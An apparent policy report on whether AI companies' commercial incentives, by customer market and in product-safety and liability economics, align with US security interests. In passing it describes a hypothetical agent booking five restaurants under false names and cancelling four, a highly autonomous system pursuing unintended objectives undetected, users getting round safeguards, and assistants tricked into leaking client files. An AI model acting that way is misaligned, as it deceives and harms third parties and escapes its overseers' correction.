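# Whether Commercial Incentives and National Security Interests Align in the Market for AI Models and Applications

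## The question, the customers and the security interests

The market for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the companies that train AI models, the companies that build products on them, and the customers of both. It matters to national security because private firms, rather than governments, develop the most capable systems, and some of those systems' capabilities have military or criminal uses. In nuclear energy, by contrast, European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the weapons, and private companies entered only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them to build civilian power plants. AI companies are selling their technology while still learning what it can do.

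Companies design products for the customers they hope to win. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease ask whether the most lucrative customers will want the safety that national security needs. If they do, competition will produce some of the safety that the government would otherwise have to secure. If they don't, a company that adds a safeguard (a measure that limits misuse or misbehaviour, such as refusals, monitoring or identity checks) bears a cost mainly for others' benefit. Earlier writing on AI and security looked mostly at the temptation to cut corners in a race to release new models, which Gertz and Kilcrease think is only one of the ways commerce affects security.

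The question concerns two layers of the industry. Firms in the model layer train and sell general-purpose models. Firms in the application layer use those models to build products and services for end users, such as a chatbot or a tool that writes software. Many firms work in both layers. OpenAI, for example, trains models and sells ChatGPT. Chips and data centres form a separate layer, where chip makers already earn large profits and the security argument is mainly about which countries may buy chips.

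### Misuse, misalignment and who pays for them

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It doesn't require a faulty product, just as a getaway driver can misuse a car that works perfectly. Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intends, and it can occur without anyone meaning harm. For example, a satnav designed to find only the shortest route may send a lorry down a farm track. The customer who buys a misaligned product is often the first to suffer from it. With misuse, the customer may be the one seeking help to write malicious software, and the victims are other people.

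A market may supply too little protection when there are externalities, which are costs that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Gertz and Kilcrease give the example of a home internet router. A compromised router can threaten the wider network as well as its owner's data, but the owner has little incentive to act on the wider danger. If owners had to pay for that damage, they would internalise the cost, meaning they would take it into account when choosing a router.

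Information asymmetry exists when the seller knows the quality of the product and the buyer does not. Diners can judge the soup but cannot see the kitchen, so a restaurant that keeps its kitchen unusually clean may struggle to charge more. Similarly, a buyer who cares about safety may be unable to recognise it. Even a buyer who can recognise it may have no reason to pay for it, and both problems can arise in the same sale.

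### What national security asks for

Gertz and Kilcrease set out three US interests, and their terms are broader than "safe AI".

One security interest is to enable beneficial uses while limiting misuse. The benefits depend on wide adoption, which also makes capable systems available to people who want to mount cyberattacks, develop biological or chemical weapons, or produce disinformation at scale. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of previously unknown ways to exploit software, and it voluntarily withheld the model from public release. Developers choose their own safeguards, users find ways around them, and anyone with enough technical skill can remove them from an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

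Another security interest is that AI systems behave reliably and remain controllable. Mild failures include misreading an instruction or giving an unreliable answer. In a severe failure, a highly autonomous system would pursue objectives its operators did not intend, in ways they could not easily detect or correct. Developers train models to do what users want, but they still have great difficulty explaining why a model acts as it does.

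The remaining interest is geopolitical advantage. The United States wants to stay ahead of its competitors, above all China, in developing AI and spreading it around the world, partly because AI has military uses. A rival that captured much of the global market could also use other countries' dependence on its products as economic leverage.

These interests conflict. A government set on staying ahead may give misuse and misalignment lower priority, while a government that paused development until it had resolved both risks might lose its lead to a country that did not pause. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Gertz and Kilcrease want US companies to offer more of them so that the market isn't left to Chinese developers, but acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters lets others remove its safeguards. They want policy to advance all three interests without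 sacrificing any, but give no rule for choosing among them when that isn't possible.

Governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. Gertz and Kilcrease expect them to differ over the use of AI to control domestic populations or to gain military advantage, and they think the risk is higher where the government is not democratic. One state may buy a policing tool that another regards as an instrument of repression. So whether a customer wants what national security requires can depend on the customer's country, even when the specification is the same.

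### Who buys AI and how they pay

The paper sorts customers into four end markets: enterprise, consumer, government and internal (a developer's use of its own AI). The markets' relative size matters because the companies that serve the richest one will earn the most and so have the most influence over how the technology develops.

Enterprises mostly buy AI to make software engineers more productive and to automate back-office work such as IT support. Gertz and Kilcrease report that insiders generally expect this to become the largest market, and they describe its business model as high-priced recurring subscriptions. In 2025, however, Anthropic earned most of its revenue from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on the company's confidential filing for an initial public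 offering (IPO), reports that these customers brought in about $3.8 billion of the nearly $4.6 billion total (roughly 83 percent), while subscriptions brought in $789 million (roughly 17 percent).

Those shares divide revenue by payment method, not customer type, so they don't show how much comes from enterprises. But investor documents that Gertz and Kilcrease cite show Anthropic earning a substantial majority of its revenue from enterprises. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that by the time of its public filing in October 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier.

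Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. In principle, the largest customers can therefore insist on safety. But Anthropic did not name the five, and it matters whether they are banks with large compliance departments or application companies that resell the model's output to people they barely know.

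OpenAI began with consumers and has moved towards business customers. Projections available to Gertz and Kilcrease in the spring showed enterprises supplying around 40 percent of its revenue by 2030. In August 2026, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told shareholders that revenue had already been about 60 percent consumer and 40 percent enterprise at the start of the year, and that most of it now came from enterprises. CNBC reported her account, as did IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which adds that enterprise revenue grew 32 percent in July alone and consumer revenue 20 percent. Friar had earlier expected the two to become equal only at the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, again said that enterprises supplied more than half of revenue, but he gave no exact figure.

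Enterprises are now the main source of revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which has relied on them longer, also reports more total revenue, about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. The gap is partly due to accounting. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales.

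Consumers use general chatbots, tools for health, shopping or personal finance, and AI companions that offer a continuing emotional relationship. Most pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The other sources of consumer revenue are advertising, commissions on shopping links and the sale of data, all of which reward a company for attracting many users and keeping them engaged. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it was on course to earn $1 billion a year from it. That is still a small share of the company's annualised revenue, which it put at about $50 billion in September.

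Government agencies buy through procurement. Like enterprises, they usually want to make their offices more productive or improve the services they provide. Unlike enterprises, they hold military and police powers, so an error may kill someone. Many foreign governments also want "sovereign AI", meaning local infrastructure and control over the models they depend on. Neither OpenAI's consumer–enterprise split nor Anthropic's division by payment method has a separate line for government. Government's attitude may matter beyond its own purchases, though. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about this.

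In the internal market, a developer uses its own model to write code for the next one, target advertisements better or trade shares, and no outside customer pays for the AI. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient model unsettled the industry in early 2025, began as a side project of a quantitative trading firm. Revenue tables leave out internal use, but it may matter far more than that omission suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as saying in its prospectus that AI that helps to build its own successors is the core of its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If this commentator's reading of a long legal document is right, a developer may be its own most important customer.

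### What each market is likely to demand

Gertz and Kilcrease expect established enterprises to be cautious because they answer to regulators and have reputations to protect. Their IT and security departments can also monitor AI systems in use. An electricity company whose AI system disrupted supply might face legal claims as well as embarrassment. If customers like these bring in the most money, AI companies could compete to show that their models are reliable and understandable, which would also bring some benefit to everyone else.

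The paper describes two obstacles. Cautious enterprises may not buy at all, which would reduce their influence over the market. Those that do want a safe product may be unable to identify one. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model and its tests, but the cards follow no common format and are mainly useful to technical readers. A firm choosing between two applications can't easily tell from the cards which is riskier in its own setting. It may buy a riskier product than it would like, or buy nothing.

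Enterprise caution also has limits, even when buyers are well informed. A bank wants an assistant that follows instructions and keeps client records private. It gains much less from a safeguard that stops another customer of the same model from writing malware. The prediction is therefore more convincing for misalignment than for misuse, except where the misuse is likely to target the enterprise itself.

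Gertz and Kilcrease expect weaker demand for security from consumers. People may worry about a breach that exposes their own data but care less about whether the product they use makes cyberattacks easier in general. Experience with earlier online services suggests that few will study the terms and conditions. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore see more reason for the law to intervene in the consumer market, though they consider the extent of developers' liability highly uncertain.

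Governments should be the most cautious buyers, especially for military work, where an unpredictable system is unacceptable. They are also more likely than any other customer to consider the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, and their purchasing rules can become standards for private buyers. But a government may press a company to relax its safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease cite the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example.

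Internal use worries them because outsiders cannot see it. A company that never intends to release a model may spend less on safeguards, and the model could still leak. They imagine a biotechnology firm that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping a model in-house makes deliberate misuse less likely because it restricts access to a small group of approved users. But this protection depends on the people and controls inside the company, and on how the model behaves when few outsiders can check it.

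All of this is informed conjecture. Gertz and Kilcrease drew on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates, with AI companies, their business customers, investors, safety experts, economists and officials. They acknowledge that they did not set out to prove that one market structure causes better security outcomes than another. Confidentiality probably made the interviewees more candid, but readers cannot check what they said. The expectation that enterprises will be the dominant customers came from venture capitalists and employees of AI companies, whose money or careers depend on it. Later revenue figures support that expectation, but they cannot show that enterprises buy AI for its safety rather than its speed or price.

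### Two views of whether safety sells

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He argues that enterprises want models they can control, which makes safety a selling point. He has an obvious interest in this being true, since his company depends on enterprise customers and presents itself as the safety-first developer. The argument is attractive mainly because it relies on self-interest rather than public spirit. A firm that gives an AI system real work loses money when the system doesn't follow instructions, and will pay to avoid that.

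Dean Ball, a former AI official in the Trump administration, is more sceptical. He thinks market actors have weak incentives to prevent harm in the worst cases. There are good reasons to agree with him. Catastrophes are rare enough for buyers to ignore when comparing products, and most of the victims would have had no part in the sale. The cost could also exceed the responsible company's assets, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

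Anthropic's documents give each man some support. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Muppidi and Hirsch note that the company lists product liability and damage to its reputation among the possible consequences. Anthropic therefore expects to bear at least part of the harm itself. But its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic would have less need for this legal form if it trusted customers to pay for all the safety the public needs.

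Amodei's and Ball's claims are compatible if they apply to different harms. Sellers have a much stronger commercial reason to prevent frequent failures that hurt their buyers than rare ones that hurt strangers. It is harder to say how far protection against frequent failures also guards against rare ones. A company that monitors its AI agents to stop them deleting customer files may also catch an agent attempting something far worse. But a filter that blocks help with biological weapons has fewer ordinary commercial uses, and if it mistakenly refuses a laboratory's legitimate questions, the laboratory may prefer a supplier without one.

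## When a buyer pays for safety, in economic theory

The economics of product safety took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, usually with cars and household goods as examples. According to this theory, a seller who cares only about profit will still make a safe product if the buyer bears the loss when the product fails, can judge how likely failure is, and has a safer alternative. AI systems meet these conditions for only some kinds of harm.

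### The full price of a risky product

Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, defined the full price of a risky product as its purchase price plus the damage the owner should expect from accidents. A buyer who knows the risks chooses the version with the lowest full price.

A hypothetical coding agent costs $1,000 a month and does its user an average of $300 of damage a month, perhaps by deleting needed files. A safer agent costs $1,100 and does $50 of damage. Their full prices, including damage, are $1,300 and $1,150, so a well-informed customer pays the extra $100 for the safer one. Even if neither company cares about safety for its own sake, the one selling the less safe agent must then improve it or cut its price by $150 to match its competitor.

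The US National Commission on Product Safety had reported that consumers faced many unreasonably dangerous products. Oi argued that economic theory doesn't support the popular belief that making sellers pay for accidents would discourage such products. Under fairly plausible conditions, making sellers pay would even increase production of the riskier versions. This could happen, for example, because a customer who expects compensation for every accident has less reason to avoid the cheap, dangerous version.

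Daughety and Reinganum's survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2010) states the argument in general terms. Let x be the care a firm takes, c(x) the cost of making one unit, and h(x) the harm a buyer should expect from it. More care raises c and lowers h. A buyer who can see x deducts h(x) from what she will pay, so expected harm reduces the firm's profit just as production costs do. The firm therefore chooses the x that minimises c(x) + h(x). Because only the buyer suffers harm in this model, that level of care is also best for society.

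Liability adds little in such a market. If the firm must compensate its customers, it raises the price to cover the compensation, and each side also expects legal costs of k(x) per unit. The firm therefore minimises c(x) + h(x) + 2k(x). It takes somewhat more care to avoid lawsuits, but the product costs more and people buy less of it. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that society is better off without liability in this idealised case.

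In the economic model, a monopolist sells less than competing firms would but takes the same care, because customers will still pay more for a safer product. Even without a rival supplier, a customer can pay the same supplier for a safer version, or use less. This is somewhat reassuring for the AI model layer, where there are few suppliers. But the theory assumes that someone knows how to make the product safer at a price customers would accept. When developers can't explain why their models misbehave, customers can pay less or stay away, but there may be no safer version to buy.

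### Buyers who cannot judge the risk

Oi's argument depends on customers knowing the risks. Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that safety is a problem only when customers don't know the risks, so basing policy on a model of fully informed buyers is unwise. Oi (1974), in a rejoinder also titled *The Economics of Product Safety*, answered that policy should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, a goal he thought Goldberg had largely ignored. Both can be right, because the goal is sensible but buyers who don't know the risks won't reach it on their own.

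According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary of Michael Spence's 1977 work, a competitive market without liability will not produce the right level of care if consumers overestimate or underestimate a product's safety. If the customer in the earlier example believes that the careless agent does only $75 of damage a month, its full price seems to be $1,075, which is less than the careful agent's $1,150, so the customer buys the wrong one. In Spence's model, strict liability restores the right level of care because the seller pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so its costs depend on the actual risk, whatever the customer believes.

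Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, found that when firms have market power, strict liability still leads to the right level of safety but leaves output too low. In their analysis, if market power is great enough, a negligence rule is better, under which a firm pays only when it has failed to take due care. Customers then bear the remaining damage but underestimate it, so they buy more, which offsets the firm's tendency to sell too little.

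A customer may also have accurate beliefs about products on average and still be unable to tell one from another. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how this can destroy a market. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a potential buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from a sale. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car on offer is again worth less to a buyer than its price. This happens at every price, so nobody trades.

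A developer that spends heavily on safety is like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's used-car market. Customers who can't distinguish its model from a careless developer's will pay only what an average model is worth to them. Akerlof noted that in such markets the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. One company's careful work may therefore improve the reputation of AI models in general, including those of its careless competitors. He also saw an opportunity for merchants who can recognise and guarantee quality. An application company that tests several models before choosing one for its clients could fill this role if it judges models better than its clients can.

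While at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this literature to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They concluded that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as other companies, but that these incentives appear weaker. Customers who can't judge a complex model could wait to see which products fail, but waiting is dangerous when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

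Developers may not know the risks either, unlike the seller in Akerlof's market, who knows what is wrong with the car. In theory, this shared ignorance does less damage, since Daughety and Reinganum's result holds when buyer and seller know equally little about the harm, as long as the buyer can observe how much care the firm takes. It is worse if both are too optimistic. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer that is too confident in its system may spend too little on safety, and a customer who trusts that developer won't correct the mistake.

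Even well-informed customers may not get the safety they want, because a firm adjusts its product to attract the marginal customer, who is undecided about buying. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) studies the case where the people who value a dangerous product most also have the most accidents. For example, a hospital that runs AI agents day and night might pay a great deal for better safety, while a small shop trying out one agent would pay little. If the hospital will buy anyway, the developer has reason to choose a level of safety that suits the shop. Hua and Spier argue that private contracts in a free market cannot overcome this problem.

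### Harm to the user and harm to outsiders

When an AI agent misreads an instruction and deletes its user's files, the damage is part of the full price, and the user will pay to avoid it. Misuse, however, can harm someone other than the buyer. Suppose a law firm and a criminal subscribe to the same model, and the criminal uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital's loss isn't part of the full price for either subscriber, yet a safeguard against ransomware may mean higher prices, identity checks or mistaken refusals for the law firm.

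The law firm may also fear ransomware, but choosing a supplier with strong safeguards gives it little protection, because the criminal can use a different supplier. The safeguards it buys mainly protect it against abuse of the systems it runs, such as a stranger tricking its assistant into revealing client files.

The law could restore some of the missing incentive by making users pay for the harm they do to others. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) found that when users have enough money to pay, holding them responsible is more efficient than holding the manufacturer responsible. Careful users then have their own reason to want a product that makes accidents less likely. When users are alike but have limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. A ransomware gang that the police can't find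 is equivalent to a user with no money, because neither can be made to pay.

This rule distorts how much the manufacturer sells when customers' willingness to pay is related to how likely they are to do harm. That could easily be true of a model unusually good at breaking into computers, since both security teams and criminals would value it.

Misaligned systems can also hurt outsiders, so customers won't always pay to prevent misalignment. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that assesses defendants before trial. If the software is biased, defendants are more likely to suffer than the authorities that bought it, even if nobody misuses it. The authorities therefore have little reason of their own to pay for a fairer version.

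The same failure often threatens both the buyer and third parties. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances or make drivers lose control. A driver who pays for good brakes for his own safety also protects pedestrians. Similarly, a company may buy an AI agent that stays within its permissions because it wants to protect its own databases, and this also protects other companies whose systems the agent can reach.

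But an agent's misbehaviour may also benefit its user. An agent told to get a table for Saturday night might book five restaurants under false names and cancel four at the last minute. The user gets a table, but the cancelled restaurants lose money. If the user never finds out or doesn't mind, they have no reason to pay more for a better-behaved agent.

So the incentive to pay depends on who suffers, but it can be hard to say who counts as an outsider. Daughety and Reinganum mention the family of a person who smokes at home. They didn't buy the cigarettes, but they live with the buyer. Similarly, a bank's depositors didn't choose its AI system, but the bank answers to them for its mistakes, so it will take at least some of their losses into account.

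### How much a firm will spend

A firm that bears part of the loss will take some precautions, though perhaps too few. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm deciding how much to spend protecting its data. One of their formulas can be used to calculate the shortfall. Suppose the firm is certain to be attacked, and the attack has a 1/2 chance of succeeding if the firm spends nothing more on security. Spending z million dollars reduces that chance to 0.5/(z + 1). The first million halves it to 1/4, and each further million reduces it by less.

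If a successful attack costs the firm L million dollars, its total expected cost is

z + 0.5L/(z + 1).

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. That happens when 0.5L/(z + 1)² = 1, or z = √(0.5L) − 1. A firm that stands to lose $18 million therefore spends $2 million and leaves a 1/6 chance of an incident.

If outsiders would also suffer $182 million of harm, the whole loss is $200 million. The best spending for everyone combined is then $9 million, which leaves a 1/20 chance of the loss. Total expected cost, including the spending itself, falls from about $35 million to $19 million. But the firm's own expected cost would rise from $5 million to $9.9 million, so it has no commercial reason to make the change. Outsiders would save about $21 million and could in principle pay the firm to spend more, but they are scattered, and many don't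 know they are at risk.

The table keeps the whole loss at $200 million and varies how much of it the firm takes into account.

| Loss the firm takes into account | Firm's spending | Chance of an incident | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million or less | Nothing | 1/2 | $100 million |
| $18 million | $2 million | 1/6 | About $35 million |
| $50 million | $4 million | 1/10 | $24 million |
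| $200 million | $9 million | 1/20 | $19 million |

A firm that bears only 9 percent of the loss still achieves about four-fifths of the possible saving, because most of the saving comes from the first precautions. That is encouraging for failures like the faulty brakes, where one precaution protects everybody. A firm that bears 1 percent takes no precautions, and misuse that hurts only strangers may often belong in that row. The exact proportions depend on the formula, but any firm that ignores outsiders' losses will tend to take too few precautions.

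Competition can reduce spending on safety further if safety work takes time. Askell and colleagues worry that when companies race to release a system first, one company's cuts to safety will put pressure on the others to follow. Suppose that for every million dollars the firm with $18 million at stake spends on security, it loses another million because the delay shortens its lead. The most profitable amount for it to spend then falls from $2 million to about $1.1 million, and the chance of an incident rises from 17 to 24 percent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may bring no great advantage, since latecomers can use a pioneer's research. They also note that drug companies have good reason to hurry but don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries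 bear more of the cost of failure.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for two broad families of formulas, including the one used here, a firm should spend no more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without the investment. For the formula used here, the limit is 25 percent. The firm with $18 million at stake has an expected loss of $9 million, and its $2 million investment is 22 percent of that. The limit holds if the firm already has some security in place and faces no large fixed costs.

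The 37 percent rule considers only what is worthwhile for the firm, so it is a poor guide to what the public needs. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to externalities. When outsiders' losses are included, the limit applies to the total expected loss, which in the example is $100 million rather than $9 million. The Council of Economic Advisers similarly warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity even when each acts rationally.

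In the other family of formulas, a very vulnerable system can be so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing once the chance of a successful attack exceeds about 70 percent. A developer might likewise decide to spend nothing on a model's safeguards if determined users can nearly always get round them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's to AI accidents but, like them, leaves out catastrophes.

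### Losses too large to pay

Gordon and Loeb left out catastrophes because they assumed that a firm cares only about its average loss, whereas they thought a decision maker would pay extra to avoid a disaster. The judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986, may instead give a company with limited assets an incentive to spend less on preventing one. If the firm in the example were legally liable for all $200 million but had only $50 million, it would spend $4 million on security instead of $9 million, because others would bear any loss above $50 million.

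In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) applies the argument to the developers of the most capable models. He compares a possible AI disaster with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He thinks no AI company is likely to be able to pay for damage on this scale. That is surely right for a loss as large as the pandemic's, but less certain for one the size of the hurricane's, at least if the developer is a technology giant.

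Friedman proposes that when one leading AI company can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest, with the riskier companies paying more. The companies would then have a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. The proposal would do little unless courts were willing to hold the responsible company liable. It might also tempt a company to take risks at its competitors' expense. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own assets first.

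Without some such arrangement, liability gives a company no reason to take more precautions as the possible damage grows beyond its assets. With $50 million to lose, the firm in the example would spend the same $4 million whether an incident would do $200 million of damage or $200 billion. For the $200 billion incident, the best amount for society under the same formula is about $315 million, not counting anything extra people might pay to avoid a disaster.

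## How much safety an AI supply chain produces, in formal models

The calculations so far concern one company deciding how much to spend, but an AI product usually involves at least two. One trains the model, the other builds the application, and each may leave the safety work to the other. Economic models of this relationship differ on whether a weak legal standard can make products less safe. The result depends largely on how application companies respond when the model developer does less safety work.

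### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy considers a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves money, but it may give a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or is fined. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by training the model on more safety data.

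The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm adds whatever safety training of its own it thinks worthwhile, and finally decides how much to sell, knowing that prices fall as the firms sell more. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b/s^β, where s = k + n^ρ.

Here s is the effective amount of safety training, k is the firm's own training and n is the provider's. With unlimited training, the cost would fall to a. The rest is the avoidable cost of accidents, which equals b when s is 1 and falls faster with training when β is higher. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 100 units of the provider's training are worth 10 of the firm's. But the provider's training helps every firm, unlike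 a firm's own training, which helps only that firm.

A firm keeps training until one more unit costs as much as it saves, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending. Its own investment is therefore

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

K is the firm's target for effective training, λ is its cost per unit of training, and A is how sensitive its profit is to its production cost. The firm makes up any shortfall between its target and what the provider has supplied, and adds nothing if the provider has already passed the target.

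Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that avoidable accident costs are small relative to the value of the firms' sales. He also assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful.

### Safety as a way to beat competitors

The firms' target may differ from the best target for the industry or for the whole market. Tsoy finds the industry's best target by replacing A in the formula with A-ind, the sensitivity of total industry profit, and the market's by replacing A with A-mw, the sensitivity of market welfare (industry profit plus the customers' benefit). In the table, m is the number of firms, γ is the similarity of their products (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), and Q is what each firm would sell if the AI model were perfectly trained.

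| Sensitivity | Formula | With m = 3 and γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A (the firm's own profit) | 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Q / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))] | 1.30Q |
| A-ind (industry profit) | 2Q / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 0.56Q |
| A-mw (market welfare) | (3 + γ(m − 1))Q / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 1.28Q |

If one of the three firms cuts its unit cost by a cent, its profit rises by about 1.30 cents for each unit it sells, because it also takes business from its two competitors. They lose about 0.37 cents each, so the industry gains only 0.56 cents. Customers gain another 0.72 cents from lower prices.

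When β is 1, the target grows with the square root of the sensitivity. The firms' target is therefore about 1.53 times the level that would maximise industry profit. They would all earn more if they could agree to train less. Their target is also within 1 percent of the level that maximises market welfare. This supports the hopeful view that competition can make companies invest in safety, at least against failures that cost them money.

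The result depends on γ, which measures how similar the products are. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the three firms' target is about 9 percent below the best level for market welfare. Competition also lowers profits, so each firm gains less from any improvement. At γ = 0.8, the target is about 15 percent lower than it would be if the three firms sold unrelated products and didn't compete.

### What the provider leaves to its customers

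The provider's incentive depends on its bargaining power, φ, the share of a firm's gain from the AI model that the provider obtains through the fee. Suppose φ and ρ are both 0.5, β is 1, and each firm pays a subscription, which Tsoy defines as a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model. Suppose also that the firms' target is 20 units and a unit of training costs the provider a tenth of what it costs a firm.

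The provider then does about 56 units of training, which gives each of the three firms 7.5 units of effective training, and each firm adds 12.5 of its own. If the four companies chose the provider's investment jointly, the provider would do 225 units, which would give each firm 15, and each firm would add 5. The provider therefore invests a quarter of the joint optimum. The customer gets a product with 20 units of effective training either way, but the four companies together spend about 15 percent more than they need to for that level of safety.

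The provider invests too little in training because it has already paid for it when it negotiates the fee, and it recovers only half of what the training saves the firms. With half the incentive, it supplies half as much effective training. Effective training grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the provider uses only a quarter as much data. The firms together would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates only its own fee.

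Safety falls below the best level for market welfare when the provider's training is so cheap that the firms add nothing. If a unit of training costs the provider a fiftieth of what it costs a firm, the provider does about 608 units. That is worth 24.7 to each firm, which is above the firms' target of 20. Market welfare would be highest at about 956 units, worth 30.9 to each firm. The provider does 64 percent of that amount, and the avoidable cost of accidents is about 25 percent higher than at the optimum.

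Bargaining is again the reason the provider invests less than would maximise market welfare. The provider obtains half of each firm's sensitivity of 1.30Q, or 0.65Q, while market welfare has a sensitivity of 1.28Q. But 0.65Q is more than the industry's 0.56Q, because part of what the provider sells to each firm is an advantage over the others. The provider therefore invests about 11 percent more than would maximise industry profit.

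The form of payment also affects how much the provider invests in safety. A fee for each token (a fragment of text that the model processes) raises the cost of every sale, so a firm in the example loses about $1.30 of profit for each extra dollar it pays the provider. The provider therefore cannot charge as much for its safety work, and its investment falls from 25 to about 15 percent of the joint optimum in the first example and from 64 to about 54 percent of the welfare optimum in the second. Per-token fees may be the more realistic case, since Anthropic earned most of its 2025 revenue from customers who pay by use.

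### Harm that neither company pays for

Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, but he subtracts it in an extension. If the harm that firms don't pay for is as large as their own avoidable cost, and training can reduce all of it, the best target in the three-firm case is about a third higher than the one the firms choose. If the harm is ten times their own cost, the best target is almost three times as high. The close match between the firms' target and the best one therefore depends on leaving out this harm.

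However, safer AI lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and any harm that training cannot remove grows with their sales. If this harm is large enough, taking it into account can lower the best amount of safety training. For an application that would still be dangerous after thorough training, limiting sales may be better than continuing to improve the product.

The provider in this model has no reputation of its own to lose, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because safer models let it charge higher fees. Tsoy lists refusing to assist with misconduct as a behaviour that training can improve. But when misuse costs the firms nothing, b is zero, so their target is also zero and they won't pay the provider to prevent it.

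*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that check the work of AI systems before relying on it. Each company pays the full cost of its own checking, but the resulting tools and knowledge also help others. The amount of checking a company does approaches zero as the share of the social cost it bears approaches zero.

Tsoy's cost function describes only lower-impact errors that become less frequent at a predictable rate as training data increase. An attack with a biological weapon doesn't fit that description, so his ratios don't show how much a provider would spend to prevent one.

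### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy's formulas also show who responds to different kinds of regulation. The table applies them to the first example, in which the firms have a target of 20 units and still do some training themselves.

| Measure | Provider's training | Its worth to each firm | Each firm's own training | Effective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
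| Products must reach 18 | 56 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Products must reach 25 | 56 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Auditors require 225 units from the provider | 225 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Fines double the avoidable cost of accidents | 56 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 28.3 |
| A subsidy pays half the firms' training costs | 14 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 28.3 |
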